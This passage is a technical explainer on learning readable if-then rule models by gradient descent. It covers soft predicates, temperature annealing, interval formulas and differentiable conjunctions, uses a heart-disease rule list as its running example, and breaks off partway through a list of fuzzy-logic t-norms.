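# Learning readable if-then rules with soft predicates and differentiable conjunctions

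## If-then rules and why gradient descent cannot learn them directly

A rule-based classifier sorts cases into classes with if-then rules, for example "if resting blood pressure is below 151 and the thallium scan is normal, predict no heart disease". People have long used such models in medicine, credit scoring and criminal justice, where someone may have to justify a decision to the person it affects. A neural network instead contains many numbers, which a training procedure called gradient descent adjusts in small steps until the network's predictions fit the data. The predictions are often good, but a reader cannot interpret the numbers.

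Some researchers build networks in which each part corresponds to a piece of a rule, so that after training a person can write the rules down and discard the network. This is difficult because rules consist of yes-or-no pieces, while gradient descent works only on quantities that change gradually.

### The parts of a rule

Xu, Walter and Vreeken, in *Neural Rule Lists*, trained a network of this kind, NeuRules, on the records of 270 patients, 120 of them with heart disease. The rules that came out begin as follows:

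1. If the patient has no chest pain, none during exercise either, and an ST depression between 0.88 and 5.24, predict "yes".
2. Otherwise, if the patient has no chest pain, is between 45.5 and 66.4 years old and is female, predict "yes".
3. Otherwise, if resting blood pressure is below 151, ST depression is below 2.65 and the thallium result is normal, predict "no".

More rules follow, and a patient whom none of them fits gets a "yes".

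The rule about blood pressure will serve as the running example. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988), the public source of such records, resting blood pressure is in millimetres of mercury on admission to the hospital. ST depression measures how far one stretch of the electrocardiogram sinks during exercise, compared with rest. The third variable, "thal", takes the values normal, fixed defect and reversible defect; *Computer-Aided Diagnostics of Heart Disease Risk Prediction Using Boosting Support Vector Machine* lists it as a thallium test result. (The introduction to *Neural Rule Lists* expands the abbreviation to "Thalassemia", a blood disorder, and prints a similar rule with the answer "yes". Both look like slips.)

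Each condition in the rule is a predicate, a yes-or-no condition on one input. Xu and colleagues write it as a function with a lower bound $a$ and an upper bound $b$:

$$\pi(x; a, b) = 1 \text{ if } a < x < b, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

For blood pressure, $b$ is 151 and $a$ is minus infinity, so there is no lower bound. A category such as "thallium result normal" fits the same scheme if it has its own column, with 1 for patients who have that result and 0 for the rest.

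A conjunction is the logical AND of several predicates, so it is true only if all of them are true. A rule joins a conjunction, its "if" part, to an answer. For example, a man with chest pain, a blood pressure of 140, an ST depression of 1.0 and a normal thallium result satisfies all three predicates, so the rule applies and gives "no". If his blood pressure were 155, the rule would give no answer, and his case would pass to the rules further down.

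This passing down makes the collection a rule list, in which the rules have a fixed order and the first one that applies decides. To read a rule correctly, one therefore has to know the rules above it. For example, a woman of 50 with no chest pain and the man's original test results also satisfies all three conditions of the blood-pressure rule, yet she gets a "yes" because rules higher in the list already apply to her.

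The rules in a rule set have no order. Qiao, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks*, give a made-up example in which a person has a low risk of heart disease if they are at most 50 years old, or do not smoke, or have both cholesterol of at most 130 and blood pressure of at most 120. If none of these three conditions holds, the answer is negative. Logicians call this form, an OR of ANDs, disjunctive normal form. It suits two classes well, but with more classes, two rules may apply to the same person and give different answers. Dierckx, Veroneze and Nijssen, in *RL-Net*, note that rule sets then usually resort to voting, which they consider harder to interpret than a rule list, where a single rule accounts for each prediction.

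An additive rule model makes the voting explicit. Every rule that applies adds points to the score of each class, and the class with the highest score wins. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, write the score of class $c$ as

$$s_c(x) = b_c + \sum_{r} w_{rc}\, T_r(x),$$

where $b_c$ is a starting score, $T_r(x)$ is the truth of rule $r$ for the case $x$, and $w_{rc}$ is the number of points, positive or negative, that the rule gives to the class. A reader of such a model has to do some addition, since no rule decides by itself.

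### Readable models and opaque models

A model is opaque if a person cannot follow how it works by reading it. A large ensemble of decision trees is opaque because of its size, even though each tree alone may be legible. An ordinary deep network is opaque because no single number in it stands for a single fact. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) describes an early attempt to get around this problem. In 1994, Towell and Shavlik encoded expert knowledge in an ordinary network, intending to refine it through training and then extract it again. The encoding worked, but according to the paper, the extraction failed because training had spread the knowledge over the whole network.

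One response is to leave the model opaque and explain its predictions afterwards with a second procedure. For example, SHAP assigns each input a contribution to the prediction, and distillation trains a small readable model to imitate the large one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these "post-hoc" methods with networks whose own structure provides an explanation along with each prediction. Rule-based networks are one of the five families it covers.

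As Kusters, Kim and colleagues (2022) explain in *Differentiable Rule Induction with Learned Relational Features*, a post-hoc explanation only approximates the model, whereas the rules from a rule network are equivalent to the network by construction. A doctor who reads the list above sees the model itself, including the odd-looking conditions that count the absence of chest pain towards heart disease, and can object to them. Researchers disagree about how much to trust post-hoc explanations. Rules that are readable in principle can also be hard to read in practice, since a single rule may have fifty conditions.

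### Why a hard threshold gives no training signal

Gradient descent starts from a loss, a number $L$ that measures how wrong the predictions are. For every adjustable number it computes the derivative of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that number moved slightly. It then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For the blood-pressure cut-off $b$, the step is

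$$b \leftarrow b - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial b},$$

with $\eta$ a small positive step size.

To adjust $b$ in the hard predicate "blood pressure below $b$", this procedure needs the predicate's derivative with respect to $b$. For a patient with a blood pressure of 140, the predicate returns 1 when $b$ is 151, and it still returns 1 when $b$ moves to 150.9 or 151.1. The derivative is therefore zero at 151. It is also zero at every other value of $b$ except 140, where the output jumps from 0 to 1 and the derivative does not exist.

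The rest of the model cannot repair this. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to $b$ is a product, and one of its factors is the derivative of the predicate:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \pi} \cdot \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \pi} \cdot 0 = 0.$$

The gradient with respect to the cut-off is zero, however wrong the prediction is. Using all 270 patients does not help, because the total loss is a step function of $b$, flat everywhere except at the blood pressures that occur in the data. Suppose the cut-off is 151, and a healthy patient at 152 just misses the rule and wrongly gets a "yes" further down the list. Raising the cut-off to 153 would correct the mistake, but the slope at 151 is zero, so gradient descent leaves the cut-off where it is.

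Thresholds are the most visible example of a yes-or-no choice. Whether a predicate takes part in a rule is another, and so is which of two rules comes first in a list. Xu and colleagues point out that if the model picks the applicable rule with the highest priority, every other rule gets a zero gradient and cannot improve, even if it would have been the better choice.

### How classical learners search instead

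Classical rule learners do without derivatives. They try out candidates and count. RIPPER, which Cohen (1995), in *Fast Effective Rule Induction*, introduced, builds one rule at a time. The documentation of Weka, a machine-learning toolkit, describes the steps. RIPPER starts a rule and adds conditions one by one, each time trying every possible value of every attribute and keeping the condition with the highest information gain,

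$$p\left(\log \frac{p}{t} - \log \frac{P}{T}\right).$$

Here $T$ is the number of cases the rule covers before the addition, $P$ is the number of those in the right class, and $t$ and $p$ are the same counts afterwards. If a rule covers 100 patients, 60 of them ill, and a new condition narrows this to 50 patients, 45 of them ill, the gain is $45 \times (\log_2 0.9 - \log_2 0.6)$, or about 26. Once the rule makes no more errors on the cases used to grow it, RIPPER prunes it, sets aside the cases it covers and begins the next rule. The procedure is fast, and Cohen reports that its running time grows almost in proportion to the number of cases. But it is greedy, because it picks the best next condition without considering how that choice affects later ones. Dierckx and colleagues warn that it may therefore overlook good rules. The loss may be smaller than it sounds, since Fumanal-Idocin and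 Andreu-Perez point to earlier work on decision trees in which greedy solutions were often optimal or close to it.

CORELS, which Angelino and colleagues published in 2018, searches for a provably optimal rule list. It uses branch-and-bound, extending partial rule lists step by step and abandoning one as soon as a bound shows that no completion of it can beat the best list found so far. The search can be slow. Xu and colleagues stopped every run after 24 hours, and they report that CORELS had not finished on seven of 22 datasets.

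These methods usually cut continuous features into bins beforehand to limit the size of the search. The heart data have five continuous features. With five cut points per feature, the two ends of an interval can be chosen from seven values (the five cuts and the two infinities), which gives 21 intervals per feature and $21^5$, about four million, possible conjunctions. With 25 cut points per feature, there are about five trillion. A list of three rules cubes these figures. RIPPER can work without bins because it searches one condition at a time, but searching whole combinations is hardly practical with fine bins. Xu and colleagues gave the combinatorial methods in their comparison five cut points per feature.

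Binning discards information before learning starts. In the scheme of Qiao and colleagues, age might get the thresholds 25, 50 and 75. Patients aged 30 and 49 would then get the same three answers: not at most 25, at most 50, at most 75. No later step can distinguish them, so a learner that works from these bins cannot represent the age condition in the heart-disease list, from 45.5 to 66.4. Finer bins would help, but Kusters and colleagues describe a trade-off in which using more ready-made conditions improves the boundary between the classes but makes the rules longer.

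### Smooth parts that become hard again

The solution is to replace each hard part of the model with a smooth one that behaves almost the same, train the smooth model by gradient descent, and then make the parts hard again.

A soft predicate returns a degree of truth between 0 and 1, such as 0.6 for a patient just under the cut-off. If the cut-off rises a little, the 0.6 rises a little too, which gives gradient descent a signal that a hard threshold could not. A number called the temperature sets how gradual the transition is.

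A differentiable conjunction combines several degrees of truth into one and acts like AND when every input is 0 or 1. In NeuRules, each predicate also has a condition weight, and a weight of zero removes the predicate from the rule. Training can therefore select a rule's conditions as well as set their cut-offs. The blood-pressure rule uses three of the fifteen features that Xu and colleagues count in the heart data.

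The model must then combine many soft rules into one prediction, as a list, a set or a sum. For a list, even the order of the rules must be soft, so that several rules contribute to each prediction during training.

Hardening turns the result into ordinary if-then rules. Usually the temperature is lowered step by step during training, which is called annealing, so that the soft parts approach their hard counterparts. The cut-offs, the surviving conditions and the order can then be read off. Kusters and colleagues note that as long as the temperature is above zero, nothing guarantees that the network and the rules decoded from it give the same answers. A network that relies on conditions being partly true may lose accuracy when each condition must be either true or false. This difference between the network and its decoded rules is called the discretization gap.

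### From neuro-fuzzy networks to NeuRules

The idea is older than deep learning. Perreault and colleagues trace it to Pedrycz in 1993 and to Hirota and Pedrycz in 1994, who defined artificial neurons that compute AND and OR in fuzzy logic, where statements can be partly true. By 1995 the neuro-fuzzy classifier had a layer of soft conditions on the inputs, a layer of ANDs and a layer of ORs, an outline that later systems share.

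Qiao and colleagues revived the design with modern training methods in 2021. Their DR-Net learns a rule set from binned inputs. It keeps the hard step in each rule and replaces the missing derivative with the straight-through estimator, which passes the training signal backwards almost as if the step were not there. In 2022, Kusters and colleagues objected that robust training needs truly non-zero gradients. Their R2N learns its own conditions, including ones that compare two features, and sharpens them by lowering a temperature. RL-Net (2023) ordered DR-Net's rules to produce the first rule lists in this line of work, but the order is fixed from the start and the inputs still need binning.

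The soft predicate and the conjunction in NeuRules come from SyFlow, which Xu, Walter and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Learning Exceptional Subgroups by End-to-End Maximizing KL-divergence*. SyFlow finds groups that stand out from the rest of a dataset, such as women without higher education in data on wages, and describes each group by a conjunction of learned intervals. It does not predict classes. NeuRules (2025) uses these components in a classifier and learns the cut-offs, the conjunctions and the order of the list together.

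In *TT-Sparse*, Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin (2026) make each unit of the network a small truth table that converts exactly into a logical formula. *What Comes Next and Why* (2026) uses soft conjunctions with a temperature to predict the next event in a sequence. In November 2026, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez examined which components of earlier learners matter for accuracy. They found that most of the accuracy comes from how the rules are weighted, and designed their additive model, FLARE, around that finding.

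## Soft predicates and what the temperature does

A soft predicate replaces the jump at a cut-off with a slope. The usual choice is the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at $z = 0$. The soft version of "$x$ is above $a$" is

$$\sigma\left(\frac{x-a}{t}\right) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-a)/t}},$$

where $t$, a positive number, is the temperature. For "$x$ is below $b$" the difference changes sign, which gives $\sigma((b-x)/t)$.

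Take the blood-pressure cut-off of 151 and a temperature of 5 millimetres of mercury. A patient at 140 then satisfies the condition to degree 0.90, one at 149 to degree 0.60 and one at 155 to degree 0.31. The healthy patient at 152, whom the hard rule just missed, gets 0.45. Raising the cut-off to 153 would lift this to 0.55. The derivative with respect to the cut-off is no longer zero:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial b}\,\sigma\left(\frac{b-x}{t}\right) = \frac{1}{t}\,\sigma\left(\frac{b-x}{t}\right)\left(1-\sigma\left(\frac{b-x}{t}\right)\right).$$

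For the patient at 152 it comes to about 0.05 per millimetre, so gradient descent has a reason to move the cut-off.

The temperature sets the width and steepness of the climb. The sigmoid reaches 0.1 at $z = -\ln 9 \approx -2.2$ and 0.9 at $z = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$, so the climb between them spans about $4.4t$. The slope, $\sigma(1-\sigma)/t$, is steepest at the cut-off, where it equals $1/(4t)$. At a temperature of 5 millimetres, the condition goes from mostly false to mostly true over about 22 millimetres.

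### From a threshold to an interval

A condition such as "age between 45.5 and 66.4" has two ends. NeuRules gives it the form

$$\hat\pi(x; a, b, t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(a-x)/t} + e^{(x-b)/t}}.$$

The first exponential grows when $x$ falls below $a$ and the second when $x$ rises above $b$. Either one drives the truth towards 0.

The formula comes from a decision tree in the form of a neural network, which Yang, Morillo and Hospedales presented in *Deep Neural Decision Trees* (2018). Their tree sorts each feature into soft bins. Two cut points $a < b$ make three bins, with the scores $x$, $2x - a$ and $3x - a - b$. These are straight lines of increasing steepness. The second score exceeds the first by $x - a$, so it takes the lead at $a$. The third exceeds the second by $x - b$ and takes the lead at $b$. The bin that contains $x$ therefore always has the highest score. A softmax then turns the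 scores into shares that add up to one, by dividing each score by the temperature, taking the exponential and dividing by the total. The share of the middle bin is

$$\frac{e^{(2x-a)/t}}{e^{x/t} + e^{(2x-a)/t} + e^{(3x-a-b)/t}},$$

and dividing top and bottom by the numerator gives the NeuRules interval.

Yang and colleagues plot a feature that runs from 0 to 1, with cut points at 0.33 and 0.66. At a temperature of 1, the value 0.5 has membership degrees of 0.31, 0.37 and 0.32 in the three bins, so the bins hardly distinguish anything. Its membership in the middle bin rises to 0.72 at a temperature of 0.1 and to almost 1 at 0.01.

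If $a$ is minus infinity, the first exponential is zero and the formula becomes the single threshold $\sigma((b-x)/t)$, so it also covers the blood-pressure condition. The interval formula is close to the product of two single thresholds, "above $a$" and "below $b$". The product has one more term in the denominator, $e^{-(b-a)/t}$, which does not depend on $x$ and is negligible when $b-a$ is several times $t$.

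NeuRules uses the same bins as Yang and colleagues but not their tree. A rule needs only one interval per feature, whereas the tree combines every bin of each feature with every bin of the others, so ten features with one cut each already produce 1,024 leaves. On datasets with more than twelve features, Yang and colleagues had to train ten trees on random selections of ten features, which made the model less readable.

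### The limit at temperature zero

As $t$ goes to 0, the soft interval turns into the hard one. The proof looks at where $x$ lies, assuming $a < b$:

- If $x < a$, then $(a-x)/t$ goes to plus infinity. The first exponential grows without bound, and the truth goes to 0.
- If $x > b$, the second exponential does the same, and the truth again goes to 0.
- If $a < x < b$, both exponents go to minus infinity. Both exponentials vanish, and the truth goes to 1.
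- If $x = a$, the first exponential is $e^0 = 1$ at every temperature, while the second vanishes. The truth goes to $1/(1+1) = 1/2$. The case $x = b$ is the mirror image.

The hard rule must also be defined at the boundary. Xu and colleagues round the soft predicate's value there, one half, up or down, which amounts to choosing between "at least $a$" and "more than $a$".

How fast the truth approaches its limit depends on the distance $d$ from $x$ to the nearer boundary. Outside the interval the truth is below $e^{-d/t}$, and inside it falls short of 1 by less than $2e^{-d/t}$. At a distance of $5t$, the error is under 0.7 percent outside and under 1.4 percent inside. At any positive temperature, however, some values of $x$ lie closer than $5t$ to a boundary, and for them the condition remains partly true. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) makes the same point about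 the tree of Yang and colleagues, whose splits stay soft unless one modifies the standard design.

The assumption $a < b$ can fail during training because gradient steps move the two bounds separately. If $a$ is above $b$, at least one exponential becomes very large for every $x$, so the condition is always false. Yang and colleagues sort the cut points before each use. RULES, the network for event sequences in *What Comes Next and Why*, clips the bounds after every gradient step to keep the interval valid.

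### An interval at two temperatures

NeuRules starts training with a predicate temperature of 0.2 and ends with 0.05. The table shows how these temperatures affect the soft predicate for the interval from 0.3 to 0.7. The last two columns give the derivative of the predicate's truth value with respect to the upper bound, which measures how much an example at $x$ can contribute to moving that bound.

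| $x$ | Truth, $t=0.2$ | Truth, $t=0.05$ | Derivative in $b$, $t=0.2$ | Derivative in $b$, $t=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (centre) | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| 0.7 (upper bound) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 5.00 |
| 0.75 (just outside) | 0.42 | 0.27 | 1.12 | 3.93 |
| 1.0 (far outside) | 0.18 | 0.002 | 0.74 | 0.05 |

At the centre, both boundaries are 0.2 away. At $t = 0.2$, that distance equals the temperature, so each exponential is $e^{-1} = 0.37$ and the truth is $1/1.74 = 0.58$. At $t = 0.05$, it is four times the temperature, so each exponential is $e^{-4} = 0.018$ and the truth is $1/1.037 = 0.96$. At 0.75, just past the upper bound, the distance to that bound is a quarter of the higher temperature and equal to the lower one. The second exponential is therefore 1.28 at $t = 0.2$ and 2.72 at $t = 0.05$, which gives truths of 0.42 and 0.27.

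At the higher temperature, a value in the middle of the interval and a value outside it differ in truth by only 0.16. The interval is too narrow for its slopes, each of which would need a width of 0.88 to go between 0.1 and 0.9. The truth at the centre is $1/(1 + 2e^{-(b-a)/(2t)})$, which reaches 0.9 only if the interval is at least $5.8t$ wide. That width is 1.16 at $t = 0.2$, more than the range of a feature that runs from 0 to 1, and 0.29 at $t = 0.05$. As the temperature falls, the truth at the centre therefore stays low for longer in narrow intervals than in wide ones.

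### Distant examples or a faithful condition

The derivatives in the table show why it helps to start with such a blurred condition. At $t = 0.2$, an example at 1.0 influences the upper bound about two thirds as much as an example on the bound does. At $t = 0.05$, it has one hundredth as much influence. If a bound starts in the wrong place, distant examples can therefore correct it at the high temperature but hardly at all at the low one.

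For a single threshold, the derivative with respect to the cut-off forms a bump over $x$. The area under the bump is 1 at every temperature, but lowering $t$ makes the bump narrower and taller. Suppose the 270 heart patients were spread evenly over a feature from 0 to 1, with the cut-off in the middle. At $t = 0.2$, the soft predicate would have a value between 0.1 and 0.9 for 237 of them. At $t = 0.05$ this would fall to 59, and at $t = 0.001$ to about one. Training would then depend almost entirely on a large derivative from a single patient. Xu and colleagues give exploding and vanishing gradients as the reason for starting at a high temperature.

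A high temperature blurs the cut-off and can also put it in the wrong place. Consider ten patients, with one healthy patient at 0.4, one ill patient at 0.5 and eight ill patients at 0.9. Any hard cut-off between 0.4 and 0.5 classifies all ten correctly. Let the soft truth of "$x$ is below $b$" be the predicted probability of health, and choose $b$ to minimise the usual logarithmic loss. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the ten truths must add up to the number of healthy patients, which is 1. At $t = 0.05$ the solution is $b = 0.45$, between the healthy patient and the nearest ill one. At $t = 0.2$, the eight distant patients each have a small truth value, and together they contribute over a third of the total. The best soft cut-off therefore drops to 0.29, which would misclassify the healthy patient as ill if used as a hard rule.

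So a temperature high enough to give distant examples influence also gives them too much. Lowering $t$ during training is a way to get the benefit first and remove the distortion later.

A cut-off can also move outside the range of the data, where it has no usable gradient at low temperatures. Its condition is then true for every example or false for every example. Yang and colleagues regard this as a useful form of feature selection. On a dataset about survival after surgery, their tree pushed the cut-offs for two of the three features out of range in all ten runs. Kusters and colleagues found the same thing in R2N. In one test, it returned a condition requiring a weighted sum of five features to exceed −1173, although every feature lay between 0 and 1. They delete such constant conditions before reading the rules.

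### Temperature and scale

A temperature has the same unit as its feature. Multiplying $x$, $a$, $b$ and $t$ by the same number leaves every exponent unchanged, so changing the unit of a feature while keeping $t$ fixed has the same effect as changing the temperature.

This matters because a network generally uses one temperature for all its features. On blood pressure in raw millimetres, $t = 0.2$ gives a slope less than one millimetre wide, which is practically a hard threshold from the start and would not train well. A condition on a feature that only varies between 0 and 0.1 would also train poorly at this temperature, because its truth only moves from 0.44 to 0.56 across the whole dataset when the cut-off is in the middle.

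Rescaling the features only partly solves the problem, because the effect of a given temperature depends on the rescaling method. Rescaling pressures of 100 to 200 to the interval from 0 to 1 makes a temperature of 0.05 equivalent to 5 millimetres. Dividing by a standard deviation of 20 millimetres instead makes it equivalent to 1 millimetre, so the condition is five times as sharp. Skewed features are harder still. If a few incomes of a million stretch the scale, a temperature of 0.05 corresponds to 50,000, and the condition gives similar values for most ordinary earners.

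A temperature from one paper can therefore be reused on another dataset only if the features are scaled the same way. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, for example, standardised the continuous features for every method they compared, including NeuRules, and did not tune the NeuRules temperature.

Conditions on categories become hard earlier in training than conditions on measurements, because yes-or-no columns have no values near the cut-off. With a cut-off at 0.5, a "yes" has a truth value of 0.92 at $t = 0.2$ and more than 0.9999 at $t = 0.05$.

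### Boundaries that slope across several features

An interval looks at one feature at a time. R2N learns conditions that weigh several features against each other:

$$\phi(x) = \sigma\left(\frac{w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + c}{t}\right).$$

With only one non-zero weight, the predicate is an ordinary threshold. With two, its boundary is a sloping line, which can express a ratio. For positive $x_1$, for example, $x_0 - 0.5x_1 > 0$ means that $x_0/x_1$ exceeds 0.5. In an experiment where this ratio was part of the true rule, R2N found the boundary $x_0 - 0.53x_1 > 0$. Intervals can only approximate such a line with a staircase of rectangles. RIPPER needed nine rectangles in a similar example from Kusters and colleagues.

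These shorter rules can be harder to read, because a doctor who understands "blood pressure below 151" may not know how to interpret a weighted sum of blood pressure and age. R2N also rarely sets a weight to exactly zero, so Kusters and colleagues drop every weight below 2.5 percent of the largest one in the condition.

The weights also affect how soft a condition is. Multiplying all the weights and the constant $c$ by ten leaves the boundary where it is but makes the slope ten times as steep. The effective temperature of a condition is $t$ divided by the size of its weights, so R2N learns part of the softness even though a schedule sets $t$.

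### Matching an event

In RULES, a condition has the form "the customer bought a computer case 1 to 43 days ago". The delay is an interval, which the network represents with the softmax form of the interval formula. The product has no threshold because products have no numerical order.

RULES instead gives each possible event $v$ a trainable weight $W_v$, and the event with the largest weight should win. The soft match for an observed event $x$ is

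$$e(x) = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{t^2}\Big(W_x - (1-t)\,\mathrm{lse}_t(W)\Big)\right), \qquad \mathrm{lse}_t(W) = t\,\log\sum_v e^{W_v/t}.$$

The function $\mathrm{lse}_t$ is a smooth approximation of the maximum and approaches the largest weight $M$ as $t$ falls. At $t = 1$ the second term disappears and the match is $\sigma(W_x)$, so several events can match at once. As $t$ approaches 0, the bracket becomes negative for any event with a smaller weight, and its match goes to 0. For the event with the largest weight, the bracket shrinks to about $tM$. Dividing by $t$ would leave its match at about $\sigma(M)$, so the formula divides by $t^2$ instead. The argument is then about $M/t$, and the match goes to 1 if $M$ is positive. If $M$ is negative, $M/t$ goes to minus infinity and no event matches, so training can switch the condition off.

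For three events with weights 2, 1 and −1, the matches at $t = 1$ are 0.88, 0.73 and 0.27. At $t = 0.5$ they are 0.98, 0.47 and nearly 0, and at $t = 0.2$ only the first event still matches. The temperature controls how many candidate events still match, whereas for a threshold it controls how wide the uncertain range is.

### Named labels with learned ramps

FLARE, the additive model of Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, describes each continuous feature with a few words. Age might have the seven labels "very young", "young", "young adult", "adult", "mature", "middle-aged" and "senior". Each label is fully true on a stretch of the scale, its plateau. Between two plateaus lies a ramp, on which one label fades out while the next fades in. If the ramp runs from $p$ to $q$, the truth of the higher label is

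$$\mu(x) = \frac{x-p}{q-p},$$

and the lower label has the truth $1 - \mu(x)$. The labels thus always add up to one, a property that defines a Ruspini partition in fuzzy logic. In the example of Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, a person of 27 is "young" to degree 0.92 and "young adult" to degree 0.08. Because the labels add up to one, "young or younger" is also a simple condition: it stays at 1 up to the end of the plateau and falls along a single ramp.

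Training adjusts the length of each segment, whether plateau or ramp. A softmax turns one trainable number per segment into a share of the feature's range, so the segments always cover the range and none can shrink to nothing. At the start, each segment contains the same share of the training cases, so segments are short where cases are crowded and long where they are sparse. This removes the problem of skewed scales.

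A case on a plateau does not help move the segments, because a small shift leaves its truth at 1 or 0. Only cases on a ramp have influence, and that influence is inversely proportional to the ramp's width, much as a sigmoid's slope is inversely proportional to its temperature. Seven labels give seven plateaus and six ramps, so at the start about 46 percent of the cases (6/13) can move a given feature's ramps. With a sigmoid, every case has some influence, however small.

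The other difference is that each rule in NeuRules has its own bounds, so one rule may use ages 18 to 30 and another 16 to 24, while all rules in FLARE share the same labels, so "young" means the same thing throughout the model. A reader of a FLARE model has fewer numbers to remember but must look up what each label means. FLARE's conditions also never become hard. In the finished model, the person of 27 still satisfies "age is young" to degree 0.92, and the rule gives 92 percent of its points.

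### Scheduled softness and learned softness

In NeuRules and RULES, a schedule sets the temperature, and the data have no say in it. The alternative is to let gradient descent adjust the softness along with the cut-offs. For a single threshold the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\,\sigma\left(\frac{x-a}{t}\right) = -\frac{x-a}{t^2}\,\sigma(1-\sigma),$$

with $\sigma$ on the right taken at the same point. Lowering $t$ raises the truth of cases above the cut-off and reduces it for cases below. This helps if the cases are on the correct side and hurts if they are on the wrong one. For the ten patients above, whom a cut-off can separate perfectly, gradient descent would keep lowering $t$ towards zero. Add one ill patient at 0.2, and no cut-off separates the classes any longer. The best $t$ is then some positive number. Statisticians will recognise logistic regression, in which $1/t$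 is the coefficient of the feature.

A trained temperature therefore adapts to how much the classes overlap, which is useful for predicting probabilities. It produces a hard rule only when the data allow one, and most data do not. A system that has to end with hard rules therefore needs something besides the data to harden them, such as a temperature schedule.

Several systems learn softness without treating the temperature as a separate trainable number. R2N does so through the size of its weights. So does the model in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017), in which each branching point applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum of the inputs. That model also multiplies the sum by an inverse temperature, because the decisions would otherwise come out very soft. FLARE learns the widths of its ramps. For features with more than 32 categories, it places the categories as points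 in a space and describes groups of them with bell-shaped regions:

$$\mu(z) = e^{-\lVert z-m\rVert^2/(2s^2)},$$

where $z$ is the point of a category and $m$ the centre of the region. The width $s$ is trainable and plays the part of a temperature, one for each region.

One can also leave the softness fixed, as Jamalifard, Lei and colleagues (2026) do in *A Neuro-Symbolic System for Interpretable Multimodal Physiological Signals Integration*, which detects fatigue from eye movements and blood flow in the brain. Their network computes four scores between 0 and 1 and applies the soft threshold $\sigma(2(C - \theta))$ to each score $C$, with a trainable cut-off $\theta$. They call the factor 2 a temperature, but it multiplies rather than divides, so it corresponds to $t = 0.5$ in the terms used here. With the cut-off at its starting value of 0.5, the truth of "the score is high" can only vary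 between 0.27 and 0.73, so no condition in the if-then rules is ever clearly true or false.

### Are learned thresholds better than fixed ones?

Learning cut-offs is worthwhile only if they beat bins chosen in advance. Xu and colleagues tested this by retraining NeuRules on pre-binned data. They used bins of equal width ("uniform"), bins around clusters of values ("k-means") and bins with equal numbers of cases ("quantile"). The measure is weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes, weighted by class size.

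The paper's text and its appendix table disagree on the result. In the text, F1 falls by an average of 0.04 with uniform bins and 0.03 with k-means bins. In the table, which covers 20 datasets, the average losses are 0.05 for uniform bins and 0.14 for both k-means and quantile bins. The individual scores in the table average to these figures. The text and table also differ on individual datasets. For the Credit Card data, the k-means loss is 0.05 in the text, but the table shows a fall from 0.79 to 0.68.

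The 0.14 figure is doubtful. The k-means and quantile columns are identical in all 20 rows, which is unlikely for two different binning methods. The two largest losses, 0.60 on Android Malware and 0.50 on Phishing, are on datasets with no continuous features, so there is nothing to bin. The scores on these datasets, 0.33 and 0.40, are what a model gets by predicting the same class for every case. (If the larger class makes up a share $p$ of the cases, always predicting it yields a weighted F1 of $2p^2/(1+p)$, which is 0.33 when $p$ is one half.) The k-means scores on five more datasets, Credit Card, German Credit, Hepatitis, Juvenile and Titanic, also match those of a constant prediction. Training apparently collapsed on these seven datasets, for reasons that may have little to do with where the bins lay. On the other 13 datasets, the average loss is 0.08 for both k-means and uniform bins.

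The uniform column is more convincing, because its losses appear where one would expect them. Uniform bins lower F1 by 0.11 on average on the four datasets with only continuous features (Diabetes, Magic, Phoneme and Ring), and make almost no difference on the five datasets where at most 6 percent of the features are continuous. Learned cut-offs thus seem to bring a real advantage on continuous measurements. The heart data are less clear, since uniform bins score 0.78 and learned cut-offs 0.80, a difference smaller than the variation between test folds.

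Other systems provide weaker evidence. Jamalifard and colleagues got 72.1 percent accuracy with trainable cut-offs and 70.6 percent with cut-offs fixed at 0.5. The difference could easily be chance, since there were 18 participants and the standard deviation between them was about 12 points. Fixing the cut-offs also restricts the network very little, because it computes the scores itself and can shift them to suit a fixed cut-off. In FLARE, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez moved the ramps and made two other changes at the same time, which together added 0.49 points of macro-F1.

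Learned conditions can also reduce the number of rules needed. On four artificial problems whose true rules contain sums or ratios, Kusters and colleagues gave RIPPER the sloping conditions from R2N instead of its usual quantile bins. The number of rules fell from 22 to 3, from 15 to 2, from 23 to 5 and from 15 to 3. RIPPER's search had not changed, so the reduction came from the new conditions.

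## Differentiable conjunctions

A differentiable conjunction, or soft AND, must give 1 if every condition is 1 and 0 if any condition is 0. The designer can choose how it behaves for values in between, and this choice determines which conditions receive a training signal from a given case.

Suppose that, early in training, a patient satisfies the blood-pressure rule's conditions "blood pressure below 151" to degree 0.9, "ST depression below 2.65" to degree 0.8 and "thallium normal" to degree 0.1. The third condition is mostly false, so the rule should be mostly false too. The functions in this section give the rule truth values from 0 to 0.57.

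### Soft ANDs from fuzzy logic

Fuzzy logic has a family of soft ANDs called t-norms. The result of a t-norm doesn't depend on the order or grouping of its inputs, and it never falls when an input rises. Adding a fully true condition leaves the result unchanged, so $T(1, x) = x$. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, derived the gradients of many t-norms and studied which ones suit gradient descent. In their setting, a person writes a formula, such as "the parts of a chair are cushions or armrests", and training adjusts an image classifier until its outputs satisfy it. The t-norms have the same derivatives when the formula is itself being learned.

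For $n$ conditions with truths $x_1, \dots, x_n$, four common forms are:

- Product: $\prod_i x_i$
- Minimum: $\min_i x_i$
- Łukasiewicz: $\max\left(0,\ 1 - \sum_i (1-x_i)\right)$
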